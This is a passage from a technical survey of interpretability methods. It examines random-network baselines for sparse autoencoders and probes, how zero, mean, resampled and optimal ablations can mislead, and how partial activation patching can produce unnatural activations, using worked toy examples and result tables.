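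Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of each model. For one version, they redrew every weight at random with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. Another kept the trained embeddings and randomised the rest. A third was the model's actual state before training. They also ran a control with a different purpose, which kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with new noise each time the token appeared.

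They scored 100 features per SAE by how well a language model, given the feature's description, could tell correctly marked tokens from wrongly marked ones. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across layers, so a network with random weights and consistent word vectors looked interpretable. The noise control, which had trained weights but inconsistent word vectors, stayed near chance. The score seems to depend heavily on whether the same token keeps the same vector, and less on whether the weights have learned anything.

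The result is weaker for small models. On the 70-million-parameter Pythia, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one. This fits a 2023 finding by Bricken and colleagues, who ran the same kind of control on a one-layer transformer and found that interpretability scores distinguished the trained model from the random one. Their check was sound for that model, but the result didn't hold for larger ones.

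The features themselves also differed. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ,

where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token t in its most strongly activating examples. A feature that is active only on "the" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In the randomised models it stayed low, so most of their features responded to one token or a few.

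Features in a random network can get high interpretability scores because descriptions often fit them. "Active on the word 'the'", for example, is a correct and very predictive description. The score measures only whether a description fits, so a high score doesn't show that the network learned the feature. Entropy can't replace the score, because the noise control had high entropy throughout even though its features had no interpretable pattern.

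### Random directions inside a trained model

Another comparison keeps the language model trained and randomises part of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML), after testing SAEs on artificial data where they knew the right answer.

They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point a sum of about 20 of them. In the harder version, the most common direction appeared about once in 16 data points and the rarest about once in 300,000. They then trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time, to match the data. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

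An SAE can explain much of the variance while missing over nine-tenths of the features, mostly because it finds the common ones. With these frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity, so missing the rest adds little reconstruction error. But uneven frequencies aren't the only problem. When every feature was equally common, the three weaker designs still explained about 67% of the variance, and one of them, BatchTopK, came close to only 3 of the 3,200 directions. TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions, so the other designs didn't fail because the data lacked the information needed to find the features.

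Real activations have no known features to recover, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted ones, trained on layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B. The frozen decoder has fixed, random feature directions. The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions and lets each one move only while its cosine similarity with its starting direction is at least 0.8. The frozen encoder fixes at random what each feature responds to, so only the feature's threshold and direction are learned.

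Their main claim is that these baselines nearly match trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability. The table gives other results for BatchTopK with about 160 active features. The probing column gives the accuracy of a probe that uses only the most relevant SAE feature, where chance is 0.50. The editing column measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

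| SAE version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The random dictionary's probing scores are close to the trained SAE's. Picking the best of 73,728 features gives a random dictionary many chances to contain one that correlates with a given concept, and this appears to account for most of the accuracy. A high probing score is therefore weak evidence that SAE training found the concept.

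Still, "nearly match" overstates the baselines' overall performance, since no single baseline does well on everything. The paper's summary compares the trained SAE with the frozen decoder on probing (0.69 against 0.72) but with the soft-frozen decoder on editing (0.73 against 0.72). Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, even with only three training runs per version.

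The soft-frozen decoder, which does best on interpretability and editing, also isn't very random. A unit vector with cosine 0.8 to its starting direction r can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u,

where training is free to choose u as any direction at right angles to r. A feature can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a direction it learned. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of these restricted features being able to point exactly along a given true direction is effectively zero. That's correct, but partial alignment may be enough to edit a fact. They did try a stricter limit of 0.95, which still allows a learned component of 0.31, and editing fell only to 0.681.

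The interpretability result has a related weakness, because the score depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. In the soft-frozen SAE, the encoder could be trained freely. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. So the score drops when a feature's activity is random, but not when its direction is mostly random.

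At the other two layers, random SAEs do about as well as trained ones at editing, but this isn't very informative because the trained SAEs barely beat an edit that does nothing. Such an edit would score about 0.5, since the score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving the others alone. The trained SAEs score between 0.51 and 0.53, and nearly all the baselines score between 0.48 and 0.52. One frozen decoder on Llama scored 0.485 even though it explained none of the variance.

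Heap and colleagues randomised the transformer's weights, whereas Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE's directions. A random-direction SAE on Gemma still receives activations that Gemma learned to produce. A good score for that SAE is little reason to think SAE training mattered, and no reason to think Gemma lacks meaningful features.

### A test against many random networks

One random network gives a single number to compare with, and another random draw might have scored higher. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, propose a standard statistical test to deal with this. (The title refers to a study in which standard brain-scan analyses found activity in a dead salmon.) It works as follows:

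1. Run the analysis on the trained network and record its score, such as probe accuracy.
2. Randomise the network B times and run the same analysis on each version.
3. Compute

p = (1 + number of random networks scoring at least as high) / (B + 1).

If the trained network were another random draw, it would be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking, so its chance of coming first would be 1/(B + 1). The extra 1 in the numerator counts the trained network itself, so the formula never returns zero.

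With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. This is just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and a single random network that ties with the trained one raises p to 2/21, or about 0.095. With 100 random networks, the minimum is 1/101, or about 0.0099. Even this can be too high if a researcher tests many layers. If they test all 12 layers of BERT and apply a standard correction for multiple tests, at least one layer needs a p-value of 0.05/12 or lower, which requires at least 239 random networks.

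Méloux and colleagues applied the test to three probing tasks, with B = 100 each time.

For sentiment, they averaged BERT's activations over each film review and trained a linear probe to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The probe did much better than chance at every layer of the trained BERT, but at no layer was its performance statistically distinguishable, at a threshold of 0.05, from that of probes on randomly reinitialised BERTs. This means that at each layer, at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the trained one. Averaging keeps a rough record of which words a review contains, and words like "awful" are strong evidence of its sentiment.

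BERT may still learn something about sentiment. The probe had about 900 training examples and 768 inputs, so it could fit its training data very closely without learning anything general, which makes a real difference between networks harder to detect. The trained network's advantage also tended to grow in later layers. A larger sample might well have separated the trained and untrained networks.

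For parts of speech, accuracy on BERT was highest in the middle layers, as earlier researchers had found. Only those layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat the baseline of always guessing the most common tag. Méloux and colleagues warn against concluding that the other layers lack grammatical information. Much of this information is already available from the token embeddings and survives the random layers, so the test measures how much the trained model adds to it.

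For **place coordinates**, Méloux and colleagues followed a 2024 study by Gurnee and Tegmark, which trained probes to predict a place's latitude and longitude from a language model's activations on its name. People had taken such results as a sign that language models contain something like a map. Méloux and colleagues used Pythia-160m, and their random versions kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the transformer layers. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in coordinates that a probe predicts.

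The November 2026 revision reports an R² of about 0.45 for the embeddings alone. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the end of the network. The trained model's final layers scored higher than the random ones by about 25 standard deviations of the random scores. The paper concludes that the model learns to encode more about space than the embeddings already contain.

Showing that the model adds spatial information requires its later layers to score above the embeddings' R² of about 0.45, not just above the random layers' 0.38. A trained layer that did nothing but preserve the embeddings would keep the 0.45 and so beat the random layers. The figure of 25 standard deviations is also a poor measure of the gain's size, because random networks of the same design tend to score alike. If their scores had a standard deviation of only 0.002, for instance, a gain of 0.05 in R² would be 25 standard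 deviations.

A test that uses fully randomised weights can still give false positives. At a threshold of 0.05, up to one in twenty tests on a network with nothing to find will come out significant, so Méloux and colleagues go too far when they also claim that "no dead salmon artifacts can remain".

### Which comparison is fair?

The three tasks used different random networks, which affects what a positive result means. Fully random weights remove everything the model learned, including its embeddings. If the trained network scores higher, training made a difference, but the embeddings might account for all of it. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising only the layers is a better test of claims about what the layers compute. But random layers can also damage information already in the embeddings, so the embeddings alone need to be a baseline as well.

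Shuffled labels and control tasks test whether a probe relies on memorisation alone. If real labels are much easier to learn than meaningless ones, the probe is using more than memorisation. But an untrained network might pass the same test, so passing doesn't show that training put the information there. Parts of speech, for example, correlate with particular words and endings, which are already in the input.

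Nearly any network with consistent word vectors will beat Heap and colleagues' noise control, so it is a poor standard for a trained model, though it is useful for showing what the interpretability score responds to. Méloux and colleagues also suggest randomly rotating the activations, but this makes no difference to a linear probe. If R is the rotation and the original probe uses weights W, a new probe on Rh can use WRᵀ and give exactly the same predictions, since WRᵀRh = Wh. Rotation makes sense only for claims that depend on the individual axes, such as a claim that single neurons represent single concepts.

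The results of a random baseline depend on how the random numbers are drawn. Heap and colleagues found that random weights matched to the trained weights in scale gave results closer to the trained model's than the actual starting weights did. For Korznikov and colleagues' frozen encoder on Gemma, the variance explained was 47.5% when the random directions were drawn uniformly and 11.2% when they were drawn to match the spread of real activations. A researcher who tries only one kind of randomness could easily pick a weak baseline by accident, so the best protection is probably to run several and report the strongest.

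Compute time limits how many random networks a study can include. Probes train quickly, so using a hundred random networks is practical. Each of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs took about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor, so training one on each of 20 random networks would take about 240 hours for a single layer. For SAEs, a few well-chosen baselines are more realistic than a full test.

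Finding more information in a trained network than in a fair baseline doesn't show that the network uses that information. Interventions can test whether it does, but they need random baselines too. Even causal abstraction can yield convincing accounts of random networks if the researcher allows a flexible enough match between the network and the proposed algorithm.

Several explanations can also score well on the same network. Méloux and colleagues give an example in which an input X is 0 or 1, two internal units A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If either unit is set to zero, the other still reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly. The explanation that uses only A and the one that uses only B would both score better than any number of random networks, so that comparison can't distinguish them. Preferring the smaller explanation doesn't help because they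 are the same size. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 makes the output 1, which rules out the explanation that leaves out A, and the same experiment on B rules out the other one.

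## What does an ablation measure when its activations never occur naturally?

An intervention can show that a network depends on a component, but it also puts the rest of the network in a state that the researcher created. The psychologist Richard Gregory warned about this in 1961, when brain researchers often inferred a brain area's function from what went wrong after it was damaged. In his example, removing a resistor may make a radio howl, but this doesn't show that the resistor's job was to suppress howling. The howl comes from the remaining parts, which now form a different circuit.

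An engineer can also remove a resistor in more than one way, either by cutting it out and leaving a gap that no current crosses, or by bridging the gap with a wire that has almost no resistance. The radio may well misbehave differently in each case. Ablations have the same problem, because researchers have to replace the component's output with some number.

### Clamped units and deleted pixels

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* found that setting a unit's activation to zero did less damage to the older networks it studied than setting it to the mean, so it used zero in all its later experiments. One of these showed that units responding strongly to a single class of image were no more important than other units. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on small photographs, they were less important, with a correlation of −0.428 between a unit's selectivity and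 the damage from removing it.

On transformers, zero ablation usually does more damage than mean ablation. These older networks probably differ because they used ReLUs, so a unit outputs exactly zero whenever its pattern is absent. Suppose a unit outputs 0 on 90 images out of 100 and 10 on the rest. Its mean is 1, an off-distribution value that the unit never takes. Zero ablation changes nothing on the 90 images, while mean ablation raises the output to 1 on all of them, as if the pattern were faintly present. These small changes add up when a researcher ablates hundreds of units together.

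Researchers who tested saliency maps had a similar problem with pixels. A common test deletes the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how far the classifier's accuracy falls. But the deletion leaves grey holes that were not in the training images, so accuracy may fall because of the holes rather than the missing information. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to fix this. They also deleted the highest-ranked pixels from the training images, then trained a new classifier on those images before measuring accuracy. Because the new classifier was trained on images with holes, any remaining drop reflects information that the deletion removed. On this test, several popular saliency methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

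Retraining, however, produces a different network, which may learn to use pixels that the original ignored. ROAR therefore measures how much useful information the pixels hold more directly than it measures how the original network used them. The shape of the removed regions can also reveal the class. For large language models, retraining for every head tested is infeasible.

### A head that always writes about 100

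An attention head has no ReLU on its output, so nothing makes zero a natural value for it. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, split what a head writes into a constant part and a varying part:

a(x) = μ + δ(x),

where μ is the head's average output and δ(x) is its deviation on input x. Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only δ.

Suppose a head writes a = 100 + δ in one direction, where δ is +1 if the subject of the sentence is plural and −1 if it is singular. Other heads supply a stronger signal s, which is +5 for plural subjects and −5 for singular ones. Training has adapted a later layer to the constant 100, so it computes

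score = (a − 100) + s,

and the model chooses the plural verb if the score is positive. Half of the test sentences have plural subjects.

| Replacement for the head's output | Score, plural subject | Score, singular subject | Correct verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | −6 | 100% |
| Zero | −95 | −105 | 50% |
| Mean (100) | 5 | −5 | 100% |
| Resampled (99 or 101) | 4 or 6 | −6 or −4 | 100% |

The other two replacements show that the head's information about the subject hardly matters. Zero ablation makes the head look vital because it also removes a constant that the later layer relies on, and without that constant the model always produces the singular verb.

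Measuring the average score instead of accuracy would hide the damage. The intact model favours the correct verb by 6 points on average. Under zero ablation, it favours the wrong verb by 95 points on plural sentences and the correct verb by 105 on singular ones. This averages to 5 points in favour of the correct verb, the same as under mean ablation.

In real transformers, normalisation adds a further complication by rescaling the residual stream to a standard size before each attention layer and MLP, and again before the output. Suppose everything else in the stream has length 10 and the head adds 100 at right angles to it. The total length is √(100² + 10²), or about 100.5. Without the head it is 10, so the next normalisation step makes everything else about ten times larger than usual. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, found this effect at the output, where removing components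 inflates the scores of all candidate words together. On GPT-2, the score of the predicted word alone gave a negative ratio of actual to expected damage, which makes no sense. Oskin therefore measured the gap between that word's score and its strongest competitor's, since a shift common to all words cancels out of the gap.

### From zeroed heads to averaged heads

Michel and colleagues popularised head ablation on transformers in 2019. According to Kadem and Zheng's *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), Michel's team set the outputs of BERT's 144 heads to zero one at a time and found that most contributed very little to performance.

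The example of the head that writes 100 is only a weak objection to this result. If setting a head to zero does hardly any damage on individual inputs, not just on average, then the model can manage without the head's information, because zero carries no information about the input. Zero ablation is much less reliable when it finds a large effect, because the effect may come from removing the head's constant output. A small effect can still mislead, since a different head may hold the same information or later layers may compensate for the loss.

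Wang and colleagues used means instead in 2022, in their study of how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". They proposed a circuit, a small set of heads that they believed did the task together, and replaced the other heads' outputs with

v = average of a(X′) over reference inputs X′.

The reference inputs used the same sentence templates with three different names. The averages therefore kept the information the sentences share, such as that a name comes next, but lost the information about which name appears twice.

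They then compared how strongly the altered model F and the full model M preferred the right name to the wrong one:

recovery = 100 × (F_right − F_wrong) / (M_right − M_wrong).

Wang and colleagues' circuit recovered 87% of the full model's preference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes in method. Recovery was lower with resampled values than with means, and lower again when they replaced activations at every word position instead of only those outside the circuit. When they replaced individual connections between components instead of whole components, the median recovery was well over 100%. This last version is closest to what Wang and colleagues had proposed, so the 87% partly reflects how they tested the circuit.

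Mean ablation also depends on the reference inputs. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit's score rose steadily as they averaged over more sentences. The mean can also be a value that the component never produces, as with the ReLU unit. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) shows a unit in the language model RoBERTa whose values cluster around two peaks, neither at zero. The mean of two clusters can easily fall in the gap between them.

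### Resampled values and the best constant

Resampling avoids unnatural values by using real ones. The replacement is

v = a(X′), where X′ is another input drawn at random.

Chan and colleagues introduced causal scrubbing in 2022. The researcher first states a hypothesis about which features of the input each part of the network responds to. The method then replaces each part's activation with its activation on a random input that shares those features. If the hypothesis is right, the network should behave as before, because the features that matter to each part have not changed. In its full form, causal scrubbing treats every path from input to output separately. Miller and colleagues point out that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the method impractical.

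A resampled value is natural by itself, but it carries information about the wrong input. In the toy example, let the head's varying part be ±10 instead of ±1. The other heads can still choose every verb correctly, as mean ablation shows: the scores stay at 5 and −5. But resampling gives a plural sentence a singular signal half the time, for a score of 5 − 10 = −5, and accuracy falls to 50%. The head appears essential, but the errors come from the strong false signal that the researcher inserted. A resampled value can also conflict with the rest of the network, which is still processing the original sentence.

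These effects can be large. Pochinkov and colleagues replaced the activations of a random half of the attention units in the language model Mistral 7B. Its next-token accuracy fell from 60% to 50% with means, 48% with zeros, and 18% to 27% with resampled values. The resampled values came from random characters, random tokens and text generated by another model, so these unusual sources may account for some of the damage. However, the generated text, presumably the most natural of the three, gave the lowest accuracy.

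In optimal ablation, as Li and Janson call their search for the least harmful constant, the replacement is

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(X with component set to a), M(X))],

where M(X) is the intact model's output, L measures how far the altered output departs from it, and E averages over inputs. There is no formula for a*, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. This is rather like ROAR with only the replacement value retrained, which is far cheaper and leaves the network under study as it was.

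It follows from the definition that no method using values unrelated to the input can do less damage on average. Write g(a) for the average damage from the constant a. Zero ablation does damage g(0), and mean ablation does damage g(μ). Resampling draws a new value A each time, so its damage is the average of g(A), and an average can't be lower than the lowest value of g:

E[g(A)] ≥ g(a*).

The best constant replacement, a*, carries no information about the input either, so Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond that of a* to misleading replacement values. This excess is large for resampling too. For the median component on the name-completion task, a* did 17.7% of the damage that resampling did.

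They also compared the methods with counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from a matched sentence with different names. Its rank correlation was 0.590 with zero ablation, 0.825 with mean ablation, 0.828 with resampling and 0.907 with the best constant. The choice of method therefore affects which components look important as well as how important they look. But counterfactual ablation is an imperfect standard, since the matched sentence shares most of its words with the original and may leak useful information.

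Li and Janson acknowledge that even the best constant may mislead later layers, because every available value may convey some information. The constant can also help the model guess. If nine in ten test sentences have a plural subject, a constant that pushes the model towards the plural can make 90% of its verbs correct, even if nothing else in the network carries the subject's number. A researcher who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the head barely mattered. This risk probably grows when someone tunes hundreds of constants at once to test a circuit, because together they may produce part of the behaviour that the circuit is meant to explain.

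### Register tokens in vision transformers

The toy head has close counterparts in real models. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) studies register tokens, which are extra learned tokens that correspond to no part of the image. Large vision transformers tend to store information about the whole image in the tokens of uninformative patches, which makes those tokens less useful for tasks that need local detail. Registers give the model somewhere else to store this information.

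They replaced the registers after every layer with zeros, with averages over 5,000 images, with random noise of the same mean and variance, or with the registers of other images. The table gives their results for the small version of DINOv3. The middle three columns give percentages for classification (naming the object in the image), matching (finding the same point in two images) and segmentation (labeling each patch). The last column gives the similarity between the patch representations and those of the intact model, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.

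| Registers | Classification | Matching | Segmentation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 62.0 | 78.9 | 78.5 | 1.000 |
| Zero | 25.4 | 57.8 | 47.6 | 0.584 |
| Mean | 62.1 | 78.8 | 78.6 | 0.999 |
| Matched noise | 62.0 | 78.7 | 78.6 | 0.998 |
| From other images | 62.0 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 0.998 |

Zeroing the registers lowers classification accuracy by 36.6 points, yet the model does just as well with another image's registers as with its own. Zeroing also disturbs how the model distributes its attention, and in the last layer this effect is more than a hundred times as large as when the registers are replaced with their means. These models apparently need something that looks like a register in those positions, but not its information about the particular image.

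This is more convincing because mean replacement does hurt performance for some tokens. Replacing the CLS token with its mean cut classification accuracy to 0.1%, the same as replacing it with zero and no better than chance. The classifier needs the image-specific information that the CLS token carries. Zeroing four random patches lowered the small models' scores by at most one point, so the damage from zeroing depends on which tokens are zeroed.

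Parodi and colleagues argue that the replacements were a real test because they changed the model's internal representations. That is hard to accept for DINOv3, where the similarity stayed at 0.998 or above. Its registers may simply differ very little between images, like the head that writes 100 plus or minus 1. The test is stronger on an older model, DINOv2 with registers, where the replacements lowered the similarity to about 0.95. Performance on all three tasks still stayed within about one point of normal, whereas zeroing the registers lowered classification accuracy by 18.9 points. These experiments kept the models' weights fixed, so information in the registers might still matter if someone trained the models further.

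A probe can also read the object's class from individual registers. Parodi and colleagues at first took this, together with the damage from zeroing single registers, as a sign that different registers had specialised roles. The replacements showed that the models don't seem to need that information for these tasks, so the probe and the zero ablation had both supported the wrong conclusion.

This is close to a rediscovery, since earlier studies of registers had used zero ablation without such controls. But the mistaken conclusion that Parodi and colleagues corrected came from their own zeroing experiments, and they do not name an earlier study that had drawn it.

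### Keeping a circuit and replacing everything else

Researchers also run ablations in reverse. They keep the components they think are responsible for a behaviour (the circuit), replace the activations of all the others, and check whether the behaviour survives. Using zeros as the replacement can make the circuit look better than it is.

Oskin tested this on a language model with the GPT-2 small architecture. For each predicted word, Oskin identified the components that contributed most to it and ran the experiment in both directions.

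| Replacement | Prediction changes when the circuit is replaced | Prediction survives when everything else is replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 81% | 33% |
| Mean | 74% | 5% |
| Resampled | 75% | 3% |

Removing the circuit changes most predictions, with roughly similar results for all three replacements. The results differ widely on whether the circuit is enough by itself. Someone who used only zeros would conclude that the circuits alone can produce a third of the predictions, while someone who resampled would conclude almost none.

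Oskin's explanation is that most of what this model writes at a position works against the predicted word. For the typical prediction, the contributions against the word were about 20 times the net contribution in its favour. Zeroing everything outside the circuit also removes these opposing contributions.

For example, suppose the circuit adds 10 to the predicted word's score, the rest of the network subtracts 8, and the strongest competing word scores 1. The predicted word wins 2 to 1 in the intact model. Zero ablation of the rest widens the margin to 10 to 1. If the rest subtracts 10 on average, mean ablation lowers the word's score to 0, and it loses. The rest of the network helped the word win on this input by opposing it less than usual, and zero ablation hid that contribution.

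The resampled figure of 3% may be too low, because replacing nearly all of a model's 46,080 components with values from other inputs inserts a lot of information about the wrong text, which even a good circuit might not overcome. How well these circuits work alone is therefore uncertain, and the 33% is weak evidence that they can.

Oskin also searched for small sets of components that reproduce a prediction when everything else at that position is zero. The typical set had eight components. To check that this didn't depend on zeros, Oskin ran a related search that replaced the missing components with a fixed linear approximation of each layer. The sets grew only from 16 components to 18. This is good evidence that small sufficient sets exist under more than one replacement. But the linear approximation still computes something from the current input, and on its own it produced the right word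 for a quarter of the predictions, which Oskin excluded. Means and resampled values from other inputs would be a harder test.

### When zero and the mean agree

The choice of replacement doesn't always matter. Zeros and means gave similar results in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, which covered six tasks and five language models. For circuits made of whole heads and MLPs, the drops in accuracy under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. The average sizes were similar too. On a scale where 1 equals the model's full accuracy, removing a circuit did 0.56 more damage than removing a random set of the same size with zeros, and 0.59 more with means. (These figures are for the first of the paper's two methods of finding circuits.)

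The random sets probably help here. If zeroing does some general harm wherever it is applied, it also harms the random set, and subtracting one drop from the other removes part of that harm. The circuits were also large enough to include many whole MLPs, and losing those may ruin performance whatever replaces them. With circuits made of individual MLP neurons, the correlation between the two methods fell to 0.86 for one way of finding circuits and 0.80 for the other, but the paper's main conclusions still held.

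Pochinkov and colleagues found a simpler reason why zero and mean ablation can agree for single attention units. Most of the units they examined have values spread evenly around zero, so their mean is close to zero. In a vision transformer with half of its attention units replaced, accuracy was 48.65% with either method. A researcher can check a component's average output before choosing a replacement. The two methods will give nearly the same result if that average is near zero, but may differ a lot if it is far from zero, as in the toy head.

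### Testing complete removal

Sometimes a researcher also wants to study what stays constant across prompts, which mean ablation preserves. In the name-completion circuit, for example, Miller and colleagues note that mean ablation leaves intact the mechanism by which GPT-2 predicts that a name comes next. They recommend zero ablation to include this mechanism in the circuit.

Miller and colleagues show the difference between zeroing and resampling on a tiny transformer compiled from known code. At each position, the network outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. This calculation requires the position, which reaches one of the network's heads along a connection from the input. The position signal is the same for every text, so resampling it from another text puts back the same value, and the connection appears to be unnecessary. Zeroing destroys the signal and breaks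 the network. An earlier study had tested three automatic methods for finding circuits on such networks. The methods relied on resampling, but the study scored them against the connections that matter under zero ablation, and all three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues scored them against the connections that matter under resampling, all three got perfect scores.

Park and colleagues defend zero ablation on similar grounds in their study of models trained to reason at length. They looked for attention heads that became active after this training, set groups of five to ten to zero, and measured the effect on mathematics and science problems. They want to know what happens when these heads are completely turned off, and they take a large drop as evidence only that the model depends on the heads in that sense. They also argue that, because reasoning texts are long and varied,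 there is no obvious set of texts over which to compute a mean activation. When they tried mean ablation on one mathematics test, the score fell from about 60 to about 50 whether they ablated the new reasoning heads or heads from the original model.

The first argument is sound, but the failed trial is not a good reason to prefer zeros. If the two groups of heads look alike when their constants stay in place, they may be about equally important. Zero ablation on the same test didn't show that the reasoning heads matter more either, since the score fell from 66.2 to 59.0 without them and to 53.0 without the original heads. The main text also claims more than the defence supports when it treats a drop under zeroing as strong causal evidence that the heads form a critical part of the model's new reasoning circuits.

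When they zeroed heads that they had found using trivia questions, the smaller model's score fell to zero on all four tests. The same experiment on the larger model raised its score on two of the tests and lowered the other two only slightly. The smaller model may need those heads for everything, but we would also expect a total collapse if the heads write a large constant that later layers rely on. Replacing just those heads with their mean outputs would help to distinguish between these explanations.

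Park and colleagues also point out that their method follows the practice of pruning, where engineers delete heads to make a model smaller. But an engineer can delete a head and add its average output to the layer as a fixed bias, rather than leaving zero in its place. This takes almost no computation, and in the toy example the model would still give the right verb every time.

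## Does swapping in real activations avoid these errors?

Activation patching mostly avoids both of the problems described so far when researchers swap a whole activation. It changes the network and measures the effect, so it shows more than the correlation a probe finds. It also uses an activation that the network produced on a different input, whereas an ablation often feeds later layers a value that the network never produces. Problems arise when researchers swap only part of an activation, and they get worse when researchers train a map to choose the part.

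### From whole activations to learned directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain patching with a language model that knows where famous landmarks are:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component, such as an attention head.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite that component's activation with the stored one.
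3. Check whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

If it does, the component probably matters for recalling the location. The operation is the same as resample ablation, except that the researcher deliberately chooses the other input.

A whole activation mixes many kinds of information, so this experiment can't show which part of it mattered. A researcher can swap a single coordinate instead, but networks often spread a feature over many coordinates. The more general option is to swap along a direction v of length 1. Call the input that the model is processing the base and the other input the source. The patched activation is

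h_patched = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v.

This gives the activation the source's value along v and leaves everything at right angles to v alone.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds the direction by training. It requires a hypothesis in the form of a simple algorithm. For two-digit addition, the algorithm might add the ones digits, set a carry variable to 1 if their sum exceeds 9, and then add the carry to the tens. DAS works as follows:

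1. Choose a base, such as 27 + 64, and a source, such as 18 + 11.
2. Run the algorithm on the base with the source's carry. The carry changes from 1 to 0, so the answer changes from 91 to 81.
3. Turn the model's activations into new coordinates z = Wh, where W is an invertible matrix. Swap one or more of these coordinates from source to base, convert back with W⁻¹, and let the model finish.
4. Adjust W so that the model's answer matches the algorithm's. The model's own weights stay fixed.
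5. Test W on new pairs. The share of matching answers is the interchange intervention accuracy.

In the original method, W is a rotation, so swapping one coordinate is the same as swapping along one direction. The method is based on the theory of causal abstraction, under which a network implements an algorithm if the two respond alike to matching interventions. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory as a common language for interpretability and warns against stories "completely divorced from the internal workings of the model".

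### When two real activations make an unreal one

Partial swaps can produce unnatural activations even if both inputs are ordinary. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give a simple example. Suppose that the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, the points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on the edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

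√(r² + r²) = r√2.

That is 41% further out than any natural activation. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shape that avoids this problem is a box with sides parallel to the axes, because it already contains every combination of its coordinate values.

They then checked three common methods on Llama language models. The first adds the difference between the average activations of two conditions, the second replaces activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and the third is a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to swap. They measured divergence with the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the points in one cloud must move, on average, to match another cloud. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than natural samples were from each other. This is less surprising for the autoencoder, since any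 imperfect reconstruction moves the activation.

Divergence is harmless to many claims if it doesn't change what the rest of the network computes, so Grant and colleagues don't conclude that the methods are invalid. For example, if the next layer multiplies the activation h by W and the divergence δ satisfies Wδ = 0, then W(h + δ) = Wh. Similarly, if a later layer depends only on whether a coordinate is positive, an unusually large positive value makes no difference.

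Divergence is harmful if it switches on something that stays off for natural inputs. In one example, a network adds up three ReLU units and answers "A" if the total is above zero. Classes A and B each have two natural activations. A researcher tries to turn each B activation into an A by adding the class A average minus the class B average.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
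| Natural A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B, both cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patched B, first case | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Patched B, second case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the answer to A, so the experiment appears to succeed even though the first patch works entirely through unit 3, which no natural input activates. Grant and colleagues say that the patch crosses the boundary only by activating such a hidden pathway. This is too strong for their own example, because the second patch works through unit 1, as a natural A can.

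A hidden pathway can also have effects that the experiment misses. In an extended version of the network, a third answer, C, depends on unit 3 and on a signal from the context. A signal of 0.8 doesn't change the answer for any natural activation, but it changes the answer for the first patched activation from A to C. A researcher who tested the patch only without that signal would miss this change.

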